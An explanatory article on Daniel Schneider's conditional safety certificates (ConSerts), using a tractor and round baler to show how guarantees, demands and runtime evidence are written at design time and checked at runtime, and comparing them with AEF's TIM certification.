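# Daniel Schneider on engineering conditional safety certificates (ConSerts) for vehicles, farm machines and assisted living

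## Conditional safety certificates and the problem they address

A conditional safety certificate, or ConSert, is a machine-readable certificate for a system that will later connect to systems its makers do not know. Engineers write the certificate and an assessor approves it during development. Its safety guarantees hold only under certain conditions, which the connecting systems check themselves during use. Daniel Schneider, a safety engineer at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (Fraunhofer IESE) in Kaiserslautern, Germany, developed the idea with Mario Trapp and other colleagues from about 2009 on.

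The usual example is a farmer who owns a tractor from one manufacturer and a round baler from another. Both machines use the same communication standard, and a function called Tractor Implement Management (TIM) lets the baler control the tractor. The baler sets the tractor's speed and steering so that the pair follows the row of cut hay, and stops the tractor when a bale is ready to eject. Each manufacturer has shown that its own machine is safe, but nobody has shown that the two are safe together.

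The two manufacturers could analyse the pair jointly, and early TIM products reached the market this way, each restricted to particular combinations. But there are soon too many combinations to analyse. Twenty tractor models and twenty balers would make 400 pairs, and a choice of ten operator terminals and ten GPS receivers would raise that to 40,000 configurations.

### How certification normally proceeds

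Terms differ between industries, but the work follows much the same order everywhere, starting with a hazard and risk analysis. Engineers list the hazards (potential sources of harm), such as a tractor accelerating by itself, and identify the situations in which each could hurt someone. A tractor that lurches forward may do no damage in an empty field but could kill someone if people are nearby. For each combination of hazard and situation, the engineers rate how serious the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well people could still control it. These ratings determine an integrity level, which sets how rigorously a safety requirement must be implemented and verified. Farm machinery and road vehicles have their own scales of integrity levels, called AgPL and ASIL respectively.

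The engineers then look for the causes of the hazards. Fault tree analysis works backwards from a dangerous failure to the faults that could produce it, while failure mode and effects analysis works forwards from the individual parts. The engineers use the results to derive a safety concept, the set of requirements and measures that together keep the hazards under control. These might include a second sensor or a plausibility check on incoming commands. After implementation, the engineers add test results and analyses as evidence to form an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. *Runtime Certification* (Rushby, 2008), by the computer scientist John Rushby of SRI International, a research institute in California, divides such a case into three elements: claims that identify the adverse outcomes and the acceptable risk, evidence from analyses, reviews and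 tests, and an argument that connects the two. An assessor examines the case and issues the certificate if the case is sound.

All of this needs a complete description of the system. In *Assuring Functional Safety in Open Systems of Systems*, Trapp (2015) discusses how heavily safety standards rely on this requirement. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, requires developers to determine and evaluate every interaction between hardware and software. Safety standards also require them to consider all operating modes, including those of every system theirs will work with. By Trapp's account, IEC 61508 even prohibits moving software dynamically to other hardware when a fault occurs. Trapp finds the methods behind the standards outdated but the underlying principle reasonable, since one can only certify what one completely knows and understands. In *Safety in Open Systems*, the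 abstract of a 2022 talk, Schneider identifies the same assumption of complete knowledge and adds that engineers can no longer rely on it.

The baler's manufacturer has trouble with the first step because it cannot describe the tractor, and no one later in the process can either. A carmaker that buys brakes and steering from suppliers tells each supplier what the part must guarantee and is responsible for the finished car. A farmer who couples two machines has neither that role nor the expertise for it.

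### Guarantees, demands and runtime evidence

ConSerts keep the ordinary process and postpone only the questions engineers cannot settle during development. In Trapp's example, a tractor provides acceleration as a service, for which it needs another service, the acceleration command, from whatever implement the farmer has attached. A faulty implement could command too much acceleration, so the tractor's engineers write a *demand*, a safety property that their system needs from another system's service. Here, the demand is that the command must never deviate from the intended value by more than 0.5 m/s², and it carries an integrity level. The implement's certificate may contain the matching *guarantee*, a safety property promised for a service that a system provides. When the machines connect, the demand is compared with the guarantee, much like a type check in a programming language. The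 service and the property must match, and the implement's integrity level must be high enough.

Other conditions have nothing to do with a partner's service. Trapp suggests that the acceleration a tractor accepts could depend on how attentive the operator is, which special sensors might measure. A condition of this sort is a *runtime evidence*, a check in operation that yields true or false. Let D stand for the demand on the acceleration command and R for the attentive operator. The tractor's ConSert could then contain two guarantees:

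- strong acceleration is safe if D and R are both true;
- gentle acceleration is safe if D is true.

With a distracted operator the pair works more slowly. With an implement that cannot satisfy D, the tractor refuses access to its acceleration altogether.

A device can evaluate some runtime evidence alone, such as whether it has reserved the computing resources it needs or whether its fault detection is working. Other evidence involves several devices. If a baler uses two position services as backups for each other, they must not depend on the same GPS receiver, so the machines have to trace each service back through the systems that supply it. Trapp wants domain standards to define these shared checks, because every manufacturer has to support them in the same way.

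Some conditions are hard or impossible to check at runtime. Rushby recounts an incident on a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, in August 2005. The unit that supplies the autopilot with air and motion data restarted while two of its accelerometers were faulty, although its restart algorithm assumed that at most one would be. The autopilot then reacted to essentially random inputs. Rushby notes that monitoring this assumption directly would not have been feasible, because a system cannot always detect which of its components are faulty. A ConSert that relied on "no more than one faulty accelerometer" would have had the same weakness. Trapp requires the check behind a runtime evidence to meet the integrity level of the guarantee that depends on it. This prevents an unreliable check from supporting a strong guarantee, but it does not help when the condition cannot be observed.

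Before ConSerts, engineers already had certificates for separate components, with stated assumptions. These ordinary modular certificates contain one fixed set of guarantees that holds under one fixed set of demands. This works when a central integrator has set the requirements for every supplier. If two companies write their certificates independently, one's guarantees are unlikely to match the other's demands, so a ConSert contains several variants, with stronger guarantees for stronger conditions. The assessor has to examine every variant, which makes the assessment larger. The systems themselves must also determine which variant applies, with no expert present. Otherwise, the safety assessment of an individual machine proceeds largely in the classical way, according to *ConSerts*, Fraunhofer IESE's description of the method.

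### Why one system must answer for the whole

Two machines can each meet the terms of their safety certificates and still be dangerous together, because safety depends on the whole system and its surroundings. Aviation regulators have long worked on this basis. In *Just-in-Time Certification*, Rushby (2007) observed that the US Federal Aviation Administration certified only aircraft, engines and propellers, and had no procedure for certifying a software component separately from the aircraft that used it.

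Rushby's example is a jet engine and its thrust reverser, the device that redirects the engine's thrust to slow the aircraft after landing. While the reverser's doors are unlatched, the engine must not deliver more than idle thrust, or it could blow them off. The reverser's controller therefore has to send the engine's controller a signal requesting idle thrust. An engineer who studied only the data the two controllers exchange would never discover the need for that signal, because the danger arises in the physical machinery between them. A malfunctioning program can also overwrite the memory of a correct one on the same processor if the two are not properly isolated.

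The tractor and baler resemble the engine and reverser. The baler meets the tractor's demand if its acceleration commands stay within 0.5 m/s² of the intended value, and the tractor works as required if it carries out those commands correctly. Whether a command is dangerous still depends on what the baler is doing and who is standing nearby, and judging this requires knowledge of baling. Somebody therefore has to carry out the hazard and risk analysis for the baling job as a whole.

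In *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) assign that work to the makers of the system that orchestrates the others. While the systems cooperate, this one is the root of a temporary hierarchy and bears the safety responsibility for the joint application. Its ConSert contains the demands on the other systems, and its engineers have worked out in advance how weaker guarantees from those systems would affect the whole. A machine may belong to several such hierarchies at once, as when a car takes part in a platoon and in an overtaking manoeuvre.

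In the baling example, the responsible party is the maker of the TIM application, which runs on the baler. Its engineers analyse the hazards of the tractor and baler combined, without ever having seen the tractor, and add a demand or runtime evidence wherever an external cause could matter. Schneider and colleagues assume that manufacturers have agreed on this division of responsibility by convention. This assumption matters because if the makers of the tractor and the baler each took the other to be responsible, both could hold valid certificates even though nobody had analysed the hazards of the baling job.

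### Which open systems ConSerts suit

In 2018 Schneider and Trapp drew two distinctions that help show where the method fits. One is between closed and open ecosystems. In a closed ecosystem, systems connect freely but follow common rules, and engineers know, at least in outline, all the ways they may cooperate. Farm machinery is an example, because the industry knows which functions a baler may request from a tractor, even though nobody can predict which tractor will be connected to which baler. In an open ecosystem, systems from different industries cooperate ad hoc, in ways that nobody considered during development.

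ConSerts suit closed ecosystems. A demand can match a guarantee only if both manufacturers use the same definitions of services and failures, which requires common industry standards. The method also needs an application whose hazards have already been analysed. When unfamiliar systems cooperate in a new way in the field, no such analysis exists, so the machines would have to perform part of the hazard and risk analysis themselves. Trapp describes approaches that go in this direction, starting with assurance cases that systems evaluate at runtime. He deliberately begins with certificates because certification bodies become harder to win over as more responsibility moves from people to machines. He therefore prefers to leave as much of the work as possible at design time.

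The other distinction is whether systems connect while standing still or while moving. A tractor and a baler connect at a standstill, so the machines have time to evaluate their certificates, and the farmer can confirm a manual check without being a safety expert. Cars that negotiate the right of way as they approach a crossroads must connect while driving, within hard time limits and without help from a user. ConSerts are easiest to apply to machines at a standstill. They can also be used for moving vehicles, because only simple true-or-false conditions are left to evaluate, but not with runtime evidence that a person must confirm.

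### Origins of the idea and Schneider's part in it

Rushby was among the first to propose moving part of certification into operation. In the 2007 paper, which he called a manifesto, he suggested that components provide models of their behaviour and of their requirements for safe operation. Automated checks could then run when the actual configuration is known, and would need to consider only that one. A year later he linked the idea to assurance cases, proposing that engineers write out the assumptions behind the argument and that monitors watch the ones they can in operation. He meant this to supplement certification before deployment.

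Schneider and colleagues describe Rushby's proposal as still focused on single systems. That seems slightly unfair, since the 2007 paper also discusses components that combine at runtime, though it stops well short of a certificate that a manufacturer could write. Rushby also expected much more of the machines, with formal verification tools constructing monitors, and eventually even control strategies, during operation. With ConSerts, human experts set out the permitted variants beforehand and the machines only work out which apply.

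The first results appeared in *Runtime safety models in open systems of systems* (2009), in which Schneider and Trapp built safety models into systems that connect ad hoc. They named the certificates in a four-page workshop paper, *Conditional safety certificates in open systems* (2010). Schneider and Trapp (2011) then explained how to specify the certificates, convert them into a form machines can use and evaluate them. The two published a journal article in 2013, according to Schneider's entry in the computer-science bibliography dblp (*Daniel Schneider 0001*). In his doctoral thesis, *Conditional safety certification for open adaptive systems* (2014), Schneider combined these parts into a framework, added guidance for engineers and judged the approach feasible, with limitations.

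Schneider and Trapp developed the core of the method together, with Schneider as first author throughout. In his 2015 thesis, Trapp places the method within a wider research programme that had by then produced more than fifty publications and six dissertations. Schneider was also first author of the 2015 paper on Digital Dependability Identities (DDIs). A DDI is a machine-readable package of a system's safety claims, arguments and evidence, and a ConSert can be its runtime part.

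Judging by the order of authors in dblp, colleagues led much of the later development. Tiago Amorim is the first author of a 2015 extension of ConSerts, Jan Reich of *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities* (2020), and David Santiago Velasco Moncada of a 2021 chapter on certifying cooperating systems at runtime. Schneider is a co-author of all three, but not of a 2021 report on tools for running ConSerts by Andreas Schmidt, Reich and Ioannis Sorokos.

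By 2024 ConSerts had become one component of a larger plan that Schneider and colleagues call dynamic risk management, in which a system continually assesses both the risk of its situation and the current safety-related capabilities of itself and its partners. The first task, dynamic risk assessment, draws on work by Patrik Feth, Reich and Trapp, and may consider factors such as road layout, weather and the likely behaviour of other road users. ConSerts are used for the second, dynamic capability assessment. A planning step uses both results to adjust the system's behaviour, for example by widening the gaps in a platoon when sensors perform poorly. Without this information, engineers have to design for the worst case and accept lower performance all the time.

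Schneider and colleagues expect engineers to reach high integrity levels for capability assessment fairly easily, since ConSerts add only simple logic to familiar safety engineering. They are less confident about risk assessment, which may rely on AI models. The simple logic is also restrictive, because each condition in a ConSert must be either true or false, even when a sensor is only probably good enough. They suggest that later methods could calculate with probabilities. They also acknowledge that ConSerts add engineering work, because developers must foresee and specify each variant before the product leaves the factory.

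## Writing a certificate at design time, with a tractor and baler as the example

The maker of a round baler writes the machine's ConSert alongside the ordinary safety work. In *Engineering conditional safety certificates for open adaptive systems* (2013), researchers at Fraunhofer IESE described a procedure for this, based on established safety engineering, and evaluated it in a feasibility study within an agricultural industry project. Schneider, Trapp and colleagues worked through the baler as an example in *WAP: Digital Dependability Identities* (2015).

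The baler in the example offers its automatic baling service in a standard and an extended version. The example certificate is for the extended version, which uses a swath scanner. This sensor on the front of the tractor measures where the row of cut hay (the swath) lies and how much hay is coming.

### Agreeing on types

Before anyone can write a ConSert, the industry needs a common vocabulary. Existing standards specify which messages set a tractor's speed, but they don't cover how safely an unknown tractor will respond, so the baler's engineers need a standard way to ask about this. The industry therefore has to define types of service, such as automatic baling, and the types of safety property that belong to each, such as the absence of unwanted acceleration.

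Fraunhofer IESE's *Book of ConSerts* (2022), an online handbook for practitioners, assigns this work to standards organisations and suggests storing the results in IEC 61360, an existing international data dictionary. A property can be a plain yes or no, a category, or a number with a unit. For numbers, the engineers also have to specify whether lower or higher values are acceptable. A system that demands a delay of at most 5 milliseconds can accept a shorter delay, while one that demands at least two seconds' warning can accept a longer warning.

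The main choice at this stage is how finely to divide the properties into types. A single type for all unwanted acceleration would be easy to agree on, but a baler that needed high integrity only at standstill would have to demand it at all speeds. Finer types avoid this but give manufacturers more to negotiate.

### Analysing the hazards and choosing guarantee levels

The baler's engineers make the TIM application, so they analyse the hazards of tractor and baler together. Schneider and colleagues list several. The tractor might accelerate or steer by itself during baling. At standstill, it might move off, or its power take-off (the rotating shaft that drives the baler) might start.

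The engineers rate these hazards with the tables in ISO 25119. The resulting integrity levels run from AgPL a, the least demanding, to AgPL e. The standard's first part, *Tractors and machinery for agriculture and forestry* (2023), covers control systems on tractors and on the machines they carry or pull.

The 2015 example follows one hazard, unwanted acceleration from standstill. The harm could be life-threatening, and nobody could control the machine in time. What varies is how often bystanders are present:

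- Near housing, Schneider and colleagues assume exposure for 1 to 10% of the operating time, which leads to AgPL d.
- Elsewhere they assume 0.1 to 1%, for which AgPL c is enough.

In a ten-hour working day, the higher range is six minutes to an hour, and the lower range is about half a minute to six minutes.

An ordinary certificate would have to assume the worst case and require AgPL d everywhere. A tractor that achieved only AgPL c could then never take part in full automation, even in a remote field. The baler's engineers instead define three levels:

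- The **high** guarantee allows full automation anywhere and requires AgPL d.
- The **medium** guarantee allows full automation only in suitable areas, where AgPL c is enough.
- The **default** guarantee allows only very limited operation, for example without acceleration from standstill or automatic steering. The baler can always give it.

Engineers could also base the levels on speed, acceleration or the degree of automation. Each additional level makes the machines useful in more situations but requires more assessment. The default level needs particular care because it has no conditions, so the engineers must show that it is safe with the weakest tractor that can connect.

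### Dealing with causes outside the baler

The engineers then develop the safety concept in the usual way. In a fault tree for "the tractor moves off from standstill", some branches are faults inside the baler, such as software sending a speed command too early, and the engineers deal with these as they would in any other machine. Other branches lead out of the baler, and the engineers need to follow these only as far as the neighbouring system. If the tractor relies on a further device, that dependency belongs in the tractor's own ConSert.

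The engineers can either design their system to tolerate a fault in a neighbouring system or demand that the other manufacturer prevent it. Suppose the swath scanner reports the hay in the wrong place. The baler could compare the report with the amount of hay arriving and ignore implausible values. This takes development effort, but the baler then works with a wider range of scanners. A demand shifts the effort to the scanner's maker and excludes any scanner without the matching guarantee. The engineers can also do both, and may then need only a weaker demand.

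The baler's maker has much less choice about how to deal with a tractor that moves off by itself. A baler normally can't hold the tractor back, so its maker has to demand that the tractor not move off by itself.

Location is a different sort of condition because it isn't a property of the tractor's service. Schneider and colleagues suggest getting runtime evidence for it by comparing a GPS position with a map of the relevant areas. If the baler has its own receiver and map, its engineers can design this check largely as they like. If the position comes from a receiver on the tractor, they also need to specify a demand on that position service, and the industry needs a standard type for the service.

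### Writing the guarantees and conditions

Schneider and colleagues write the high guarantee in a compact notation, of which this is the main part:

`TIMBalingSwSc(1): AgPL = b, SelfAcc{,Standstill}.AgPL = d, LateAcc{30s,Standstill}.AgPL = d`

| Item | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `TIMBalingSwSc` | The type of service: TIM baling with a swath scanner |
| `(1)` | The rank of this guarantee, where 1 is the best |
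| `AgPL = b` | The general level for the service: all safety properties that the industry standard lists for it hold at AgPL b |
| `SelfAcc{,Standstill}.AgPL = d` | For unwanted acceleration from standstill, the level is AgPL d |
| `LateAcc{30s,Standstill}.AgPL = d` | For late acceleration at standstill, with a parameter of 30 seconds, the level is also AgPL d |

The parameters in curly brackets narrow a property down, and the industry standard defines their meaning. The 2015 paper does not explain the 30 seconds. They are presumably the delay before the tractor responds to a command to accelerate. Such a delay would be dangerous if somebody had meanwhile walked up to the machine. The medium guarantee would have rank 2 and AgPL c for unwanted acceleration.

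The engineers still have to state when each guarantee holds. Formally, a ConSert is a set of Boolean functions, one for each guarantee level of each service. A Boolean function takes inputs that are true or false and returns true or false. Each one can be drawn as a graph without loops, which Schneider and colleagues define as a tuple (D, R, BG, E, g):

- D is the set of demands.
- R is the set of runtime evidences.
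- BG is the set of Boolean gates, such as AND and OR.
- E is the set of directed edges that connect the inputs, gates and output.
- g is the guarantee, which is the output.

For the baler, the conditions might look like this. They are invented for illustration, though they follow the three levels above:

- T_d: the tractor guarantees at AgPL d that it will not accelerate by itself from standstill.
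- T_c: the tractor guarantees the same at AgPL c or higher.
- S: the scanner guarantees the location of the swath at AgPL b.
- L: the position and the map show that the baler is away from housing.

The three functions are then:

- high = T_d AND S
- medium = T_c AND S AND L
- default = true

As a tuple, the medium function has D = {T_c, S}, R = {L}, BG = {AND} and g = medium. E contains four edges, one from each of T_c, S and L to the AND gate and one from the gate to the guarantee.

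With an AgPL d tractor and a suitable scanner, the farmer gets full automation everywhere. With an AgPL c tractor, full automation is available only in remote fields, and the baler falls back to the default near a village. An AgPL d tractor in a remote field makes all three functions true, so the guarantees need a rank.

### Deriving the certificate from the assurance case

Engineers could write these functions directly, but an assessor would then find it hard to see where each condition came from. Fraunhofer IESE therefore derives them from the assurance case. Engineers usually draw such a case as a tree, with the main safety goal at the top, the argument in the middle and the evidence at the bottom. Each cooperating system has its own tree, which ends wherever the argument depends on another system. Three rules turn the tree into a ConSert:

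1. The top goal becomes a guarantee for a service the system provides. Each item at the bottom that begins with "if another system" becomes a demand on a service it requires.
2. Any other item at the bottom that engineers cannot settle before operation becomes a runtime evidence. It may be a sensor measurement, a manual check or an assumption about the surroundings.
3. The logic of the argument becomes gates. An argument that needs all of its parts becomes an AND, and one that needs at least one of them becomes an OR. Each guarantee gets its own tree.

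For the baler, "if another system prevents the tractor from moving off by itself" becomes T_c or T_d, depending on the level, and "if the field is away from housing" becomes L. The test report on the baler's own software is also at the bottom of the tree, but it does not appear in the certificate because the engineers have already settled that point.

One argument can yield a series of guarantees. Fraunhofer IESE shows this with a robot arm that picks parts from bins while a person works beside it. The faster the arm moves, the longer it needs to stop, and the longer its surroundings must stay free of people. The same argument applies at every speed setting, with only the demanded time changing.

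A laser scanner that monitors the area provides the matching guarantees. Its engineers assume that a person approaches at 1.6 metres per second. They first calculate the minimum depth of the monitored zone, which allows only for the scanner's response time, measurement tolerances and undetected reaching movements. They then divide any additional depth by 1.6 metres per second to get the time the scanner can guarantee. An extra 0.8 metres, for example, guarantees half a second.

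The finished ConSert is part of the safety argument, since the engineers must show that each guarantee holds whenever its conditions are true. Safety experts, an independent organisation or an authorised body then check the argument by hand. They need evidence for every claim and documentation of what each outside demand implies. After approval, the manufacturer can use a tool such as safeTbox to export the certificate in machine-readable form.

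### Where the procedure can fail

If the industry has not defined a type that the baler's engineers need, they cannot write a demand that another manufacturer's tractor could match. They can try to make the baler tolerate the fault, leave out the function, or define a private type, which would probably restrict the baler to tractors of their own brand. Each option has some disadvantage for the farmer, but none makes the machines unsafe.

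The general level in the guarantee notation poses a less obvious problem. It covers whatever properties the standard lists, so if a later edition added a property, an old certificate could appear to cover something no assessor had examined. Certificates would have to state which edition they refer to.

Overlooked variants are also mostly an inconvenience. If the engineers forgot to write the medium guarantee, the owner of an AgPL c tractor would have only the default, even in an empty field. An overlooked *condition* is much worse. For example, a round bale can roll away if the baler ejects it on a slope. If the engineers forgot about slopes, the machines would allow baling on a hillside as they would on flat ground, and no runtime check would reveal the omission. In its handbook, Fraunhofer IESE explains how to review the code that tools generate from a ConSert, but about the certificate's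 content it says only that engineers must verify that the right elements are there. The hardest part, checking that content, therefore depends on the skill of the engineers and the assessor.

The location check can fail even if the certificate is complete. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that such a mechanism must itself be safe, but they make the large assumption that this is possible. The GPS position may be wrong, or the map may predate the nearest houses. The risk also depends on where people are, which a map of buildings doesn't show. A footpath through a remote field could bring bystanders close to the machine for more than 1% of the operating time, and AgPL c would then no longer be enough.

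Trapp's rule for runtime evidence requires this check to meet at least AgPL c. The manufacturer would have to apply that standard to the positioning, the map data and the way it updates them. This could cost more than building a tractor that meets AgPL d, although the tractor's maker, not the baler's, would bear that cost.

### How the industry certifies TIM today

TIM is no longer limited to pairs of machines that manufacturers have analysed together. The Agricultural Industry Electronics Foundation (AEF) completed a common protocol and test procedure for TIM in 2019, as Future Farming reported in *Growing number of brands get AEF TIM certification* (2020). By August 2020, the SDF Group had a certified tractor, Krone had certified balers and Kubota had both.

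AEF's *The implement controls the tractor (TIM)* describes a certification with two stages. The manufacturer first has a test laboratory examine the device with temporary development certificates installed. A further certification then covers the device with its final software and production certificates. One of the laboratories is the German company DLG TestService. Under a 2025 AEF audit certificate, the laboratory is responsible for the technical results and AEF for the content of the test.

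AEF provides a digital certificate for each product that passes. When a farmer first connects two machines, each checks that the other's certificate is valid, and they exchange a shared key. They check this key at every later start, and TIM works only if the check succeeds.

Manufacturers have continued to develop and test this system. AEF released a guideline for a second generation of TIM around the end of 2024. At AEF's *Machine Plugfest 2025* (2025), a field test in Warendorf, Germany, about 100 participants tested tractors, balers and other machines in mixed-brand combinations. That September, at AEF's *Fall Plugfest 2025* (2025), manufacturers tested six TIM servers (the tractor side) with eleven clients (the implement side), which would allow up to 66 pairings.

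The AEF scheme clearly resembles ConSerts, since independently built machines exchange certificates and decide automatically whether they may cooperate. But an AEF certificate serves a different purpose. It shows that a product is genuine and has passed the conformance test, and it contains identifiers for TIM functions. In its public descriptions, AEF mentions no guarantees with integrity levels, no demands to compare with those guarantees and no variants that depend on runtime evidence. Products must meet the applicable safety standards, but AEF makes the manufacturers alone responsible for their products' safety.

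The industry seems to have solved the problem of having too many pairs of tractors and implements by holding every product to the same rules. This approach is closer to an ordinary modular certificate, which has one fixed set of conditions, than to a ConSert. It works for TIM because the industry could agree on a limited set of functions, and it means manufacturers don't have to write and certify variants.

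Fixed rules, however, cannot easily take account of circumstances. In 2020, a certified baler could stop the tractor when a bale was full, open and close its own tailgate and adjust the tractor's speed along an uneven swath. But Future Farming noted that legislation restricted setting the tractor in motion again, the function for which Schneider and colleagues had designed their three levels. With a ConSert, a baler could restart a suitable tractor in a remote field and leave the restart to the driver near houses, provided that legislators allowed it and an assessor accepted the location check.

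## Checking certificates at runtime and the tools that do it

After a farmer couples the tractor and baler, the machines check whether their certificates fit together in principle (*composition time*) and which guarantees currently hold (*evaluation time*). In Fraunhofer IESE's *Safety Engineering Lifecycle with ConSerts*, composition happens only when somebody regroups or reconfigures the machines, while evaluation continues throughout operation.

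A tractor can pass the composition check but fail the evaluation. Suppose its certificate offers the guarantee the baler needs, but only if the tractor's fault detection is working. The certificates fit together, but if the fault detection is broken, the guarantee does not hold.

### Whether the certificates fit together

A guarantee satisfies a demand only if both concern the same type of service. If the demand also includes a value or range, the guarantee must include a suitable value or range for the same property. Otherwise, matching types are enough, so a guarantee of an approved installation satisfies any demand for one.

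For a number, each certificate contains a range. Let G be the range in the guarantee and D the range in the demand. The property determines which range must lie inside the other:

| Rule | Condition | Example of a demand | Guarantee that fits | Guarantee that does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most | G ⊆ D | Delay of 0 to 5 ms | 0 to 3 ms | 0 to 10 ms |
| At least | D ⊆ G | Area free of people for 0 to 0.4 s | 0 to 0.5 s | 0 to 0.3 s |

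The "at least" ranges start at zero because they contain every moment when the area stays free. The guarantee has to cover every moment that the demand covers.

If engineers choose the wrong rule, the check gives the opposite result. This seems to have happened in Fraunhofer IESE's handbook, where a demand in a sample file limits transmission delay to 5 milliseconds but uses the "at least" rule. By the handbook's definitions, a 10-millisecond connection would pass and a 3-millisecond connection would fail. The file is only a preliminary example, but software could not easily detect the mistake, because both rules are valid entries. An industry standard could prevent such errors by specifying which rule applies to each type of property.

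The composition tool arranges the systems in a graph without loops, starting with those that have no demands. For each new system, it searches the systems already in the graph for guarantees that match the new system's demands, and draws an arrow from each provider to the new system. If any demand has no match, the tool rejects the new system.

The user has to enter the systems in the right order, because Fraunhofer IESE considered the order too complex to work out automatically. If the user enters the baler before the tractor, the check can fail even though the machines are compatible. This looks like a limitation of the tool rather than the method, since the software could retry each rejected system after adding another.

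The rule about unmatched demands is a bigger problem. The baler has one demand for a tractor at AgPL d and another for a tractor at AgPL c, so an AgPL c tractor leaves the first demand unmatched. Taken literally, the rule would reject the baler and make the variants useless, even though the baler's medium guarantee needs only AgPL c. In Trapp's design, an unmet demand rules out only the guarantees that depend on it. Trapp also assigns certificates to a machine's individual configurations, so engineers could get around the rule by writing a separate certificate for each level.

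A graph without loops also cannot represent mutual demands. In Trapp's acceleration example, the tractor has a demand on the baler's commands, and the baler has demands on the tractor. If each machine had only one certificate, neither could enter the graph first. The engineers would have to separate the services, for example by certifying the baler's command output independently of the tractor.

### Which guarantees hold now

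Evaluation starts with the systems that have no demands and proceeds upwards to the system in charge of the application. Every system follows the same procedure, which Trapp sets out in detail:

1. The system checks its *invariant*, a set of conditions that apply to every guarantee except the default.
2. If the invariant holds, the system evaluates the conditions for its best guarantee. It compares each demand with the provider's current guarantee, including the integrity level, and runs the check for each runtime evidence.
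3. If the result is false, the system tries the next-best guarantee. As soon as one is true, it passes that guarantee on to the systems that use the service.
4. If no guarantee is true, or the invariant does not hold, only the default remains.

The system in charge then compares the outcome with the application's safety requirements and accepts or rejects the combination.

An AgPL c tractor in a remote field is connected to a swath scanner and the baler with three guarantee levels. In this simplified example, the scanner and tractor have no demands. The scanner's self-test succeeds, so it passes on its AgPL b guarantee for the swath's location. The tractor's protection against moving off from standstill is working, so it passes on the matching AgPL c guarantee.

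The baler can only now evaluate its own certificate. In Trapp's example, the invariant requires that both machines comply with ISOBUS (the communication standard for farm machinery), that the baler has passed a self-check, and that the two machines work together functionally. If all three are true, the baler checks its high guarantee, which fails because the tractor offers AgPL c instead of the required d. It then checks the medium guarantee, which holds because the tractor, the scanner and the location all meet its requirements. The operator can then start full automation from the terminal in the cab.

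When the pair moves to a field near houses, the location check becomes false, so the baler re-evaluates its certificate and arrives at the default. The tractor and scanner do not need to re-evaluate anything, because nothing has changed for them.

A fixed ranking is enough here because full automation is always preferable when it is safe. In applications where the best choice depends on the circumstances, engineers can replace the ranking with a formula that accounts for them.

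Systems evaluate their certificates when they connect and whenever the combination of systems or a configuration changes. They can also monitor runtime evidence between evaluations. The loss of one condition can weaken the guarantees that depend on it, up to the top level, as when a truck in a platoon loses its speed sensor. The application then has to continue with reduced functions or switch to a safe state.

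Some evidence, such as whether two position services are independent, takes too many resources to check continuously. To check independence, a device looks up in a table what each service depends on, then requests the same information from the systems that supply those services, and so on down the chain. This produces a list of names, such as `tractor.gps`, for each service. If a name appears in both lists, the services are not independent. Trapp would run this check only at the start and when the structure changes. The check needs unique names and finds only the dependencies that engineers have entered in the tables.

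### How a device stores its certificate

The best form for storing a certificate depends on the device. Small controllers can use a *binary decision diagram*, a chart of yes-or-no conditions, as in Trapp's design. For the baler's medium guarantee, the controller might first check the tractor's integrity level. If the level is too low, the result is false and the controller stops checking. Otherwise, it checks the scanner and then the location, so it needs at most three steps. Engineers can optimise the diagram during development to keep memory use and runtime computation low.

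More powerful devices can store the certificate in XML, a text format that many programs can read. A device with a permanent internet connection could have a server evaluate the certificate instead. This would be a poor choice for the baler, because its medium guarantee applies in remote fields, where mobile reception is likely to be worst. In every case, the machines need a standard protocol for exchanging their results.

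### From a drawing to a running monitor

Engineers can draw ConSerts in safeTbox, an extension of the commercial modelling program Enterprise Architect. Fraunhofer IESE's *The History of safeTbox and the safeTbox Team* traces it to earlier programs for fault tree analysis, including one developed with Siemens. In 2013, the institute began adding safety engineering functions to Enterprise Architect under the name I-SafE (also written iSafE), and these became the basis of safeTbox.

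Safety requirements, failure models and system designs easily become inconsistent when engineers change one and forget the others. I-SafE therefore links all three in one tool, as described in Embedded Software Engineering's *Safety and Security Integrated Model-based Safety Engineering with I-SafE*. Fraunhofer IESE's *safeTbox* lists features including automatic consistency checks on the interfaces between elements.

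Schneider's colleagues, led by Andreas Schmidt, built the software for the next step, conserts-rs. Schmidt, Reich and Sorokos (2021), in *Live in ConSerts*, described how to generate monitors from ConSerts automatically and tried this on a manufacturing task with a robot. The monitors are in Rust, a programming language designed to prevent many common memory errors. The toolset has two main commands:

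- `conserts compose` checks whether several certificates fit together. It gives other software a simple pass or fail, or a person a detailed report.
- `conserts compile` turns a certificate into a Rust library, which the manufacturer builds into the product.

The library is part of the finished product, so its logic cannot change in operation; only its inputs and results do. To add a variant, a manufacturer would have to generate and build the monitor again. The library can run on a microcontroller without an operating system, or as part of a C or C++ program. It also attaches units to numbers, so a program that supplies a distance in place of a speed will not compile.

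Fraunhofer IESE's *Evaluation Time* describes the monitor's repeating cycle. The device supplies its latest measurements, and the monitor converts them into true or false evidence. It takes a majority vote over the most recent samples, evaluates the guarantees and sends the results to the other systems. A missing value counts as false. In the sample program, the device resets every value to "unknown" after each cycle, so a sensor that stops reporting cannot leave an old "true" behind.

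The majority vote prevents a single bad reading from stopping the machine, but delays the reaction to a real problem. With a window of three samples, a change must appear in two samples to affect the result. One of the handbook's sample programs runs ten times a second. At that rate, if a condition fails just after a sample, the monitor can take 0.2 seconds to withdraw the guarantee, instead of 0.1 seconds without the vote. An intermittent fault that affects only every third sample would never change the result.

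### Matching a laser scanner with a robot

The handbook's example of a bin-picking robot with a laser scanner shows how much these delays matter. The scanner provides a guarantee to the workspace, which provides one to the robot, which provides one to the bin-picking application.

At the assumed approach speed of 1,600 millimetres per second, the scanner needs this much of the monitored zone for itself:

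`S = 1600 mm/s · t0 + TZ + ZR + C`

Here t0 is the scanner's response time, TZ its measurement tolerance and ZR an allowance for reflections. C allows for a person reaching into the area undetected. Two further formulas give t0 and C:

- `t0 = (ts + ti) · n + tp`, where ts is the time for one scan, ti a delay that protects against interference, n the number of scans that the scanner evaluates before it reacts, and tp the processing time.
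- `C = 1200 mm − 0.4 · H`, where H is the height at which the scanner is installed.

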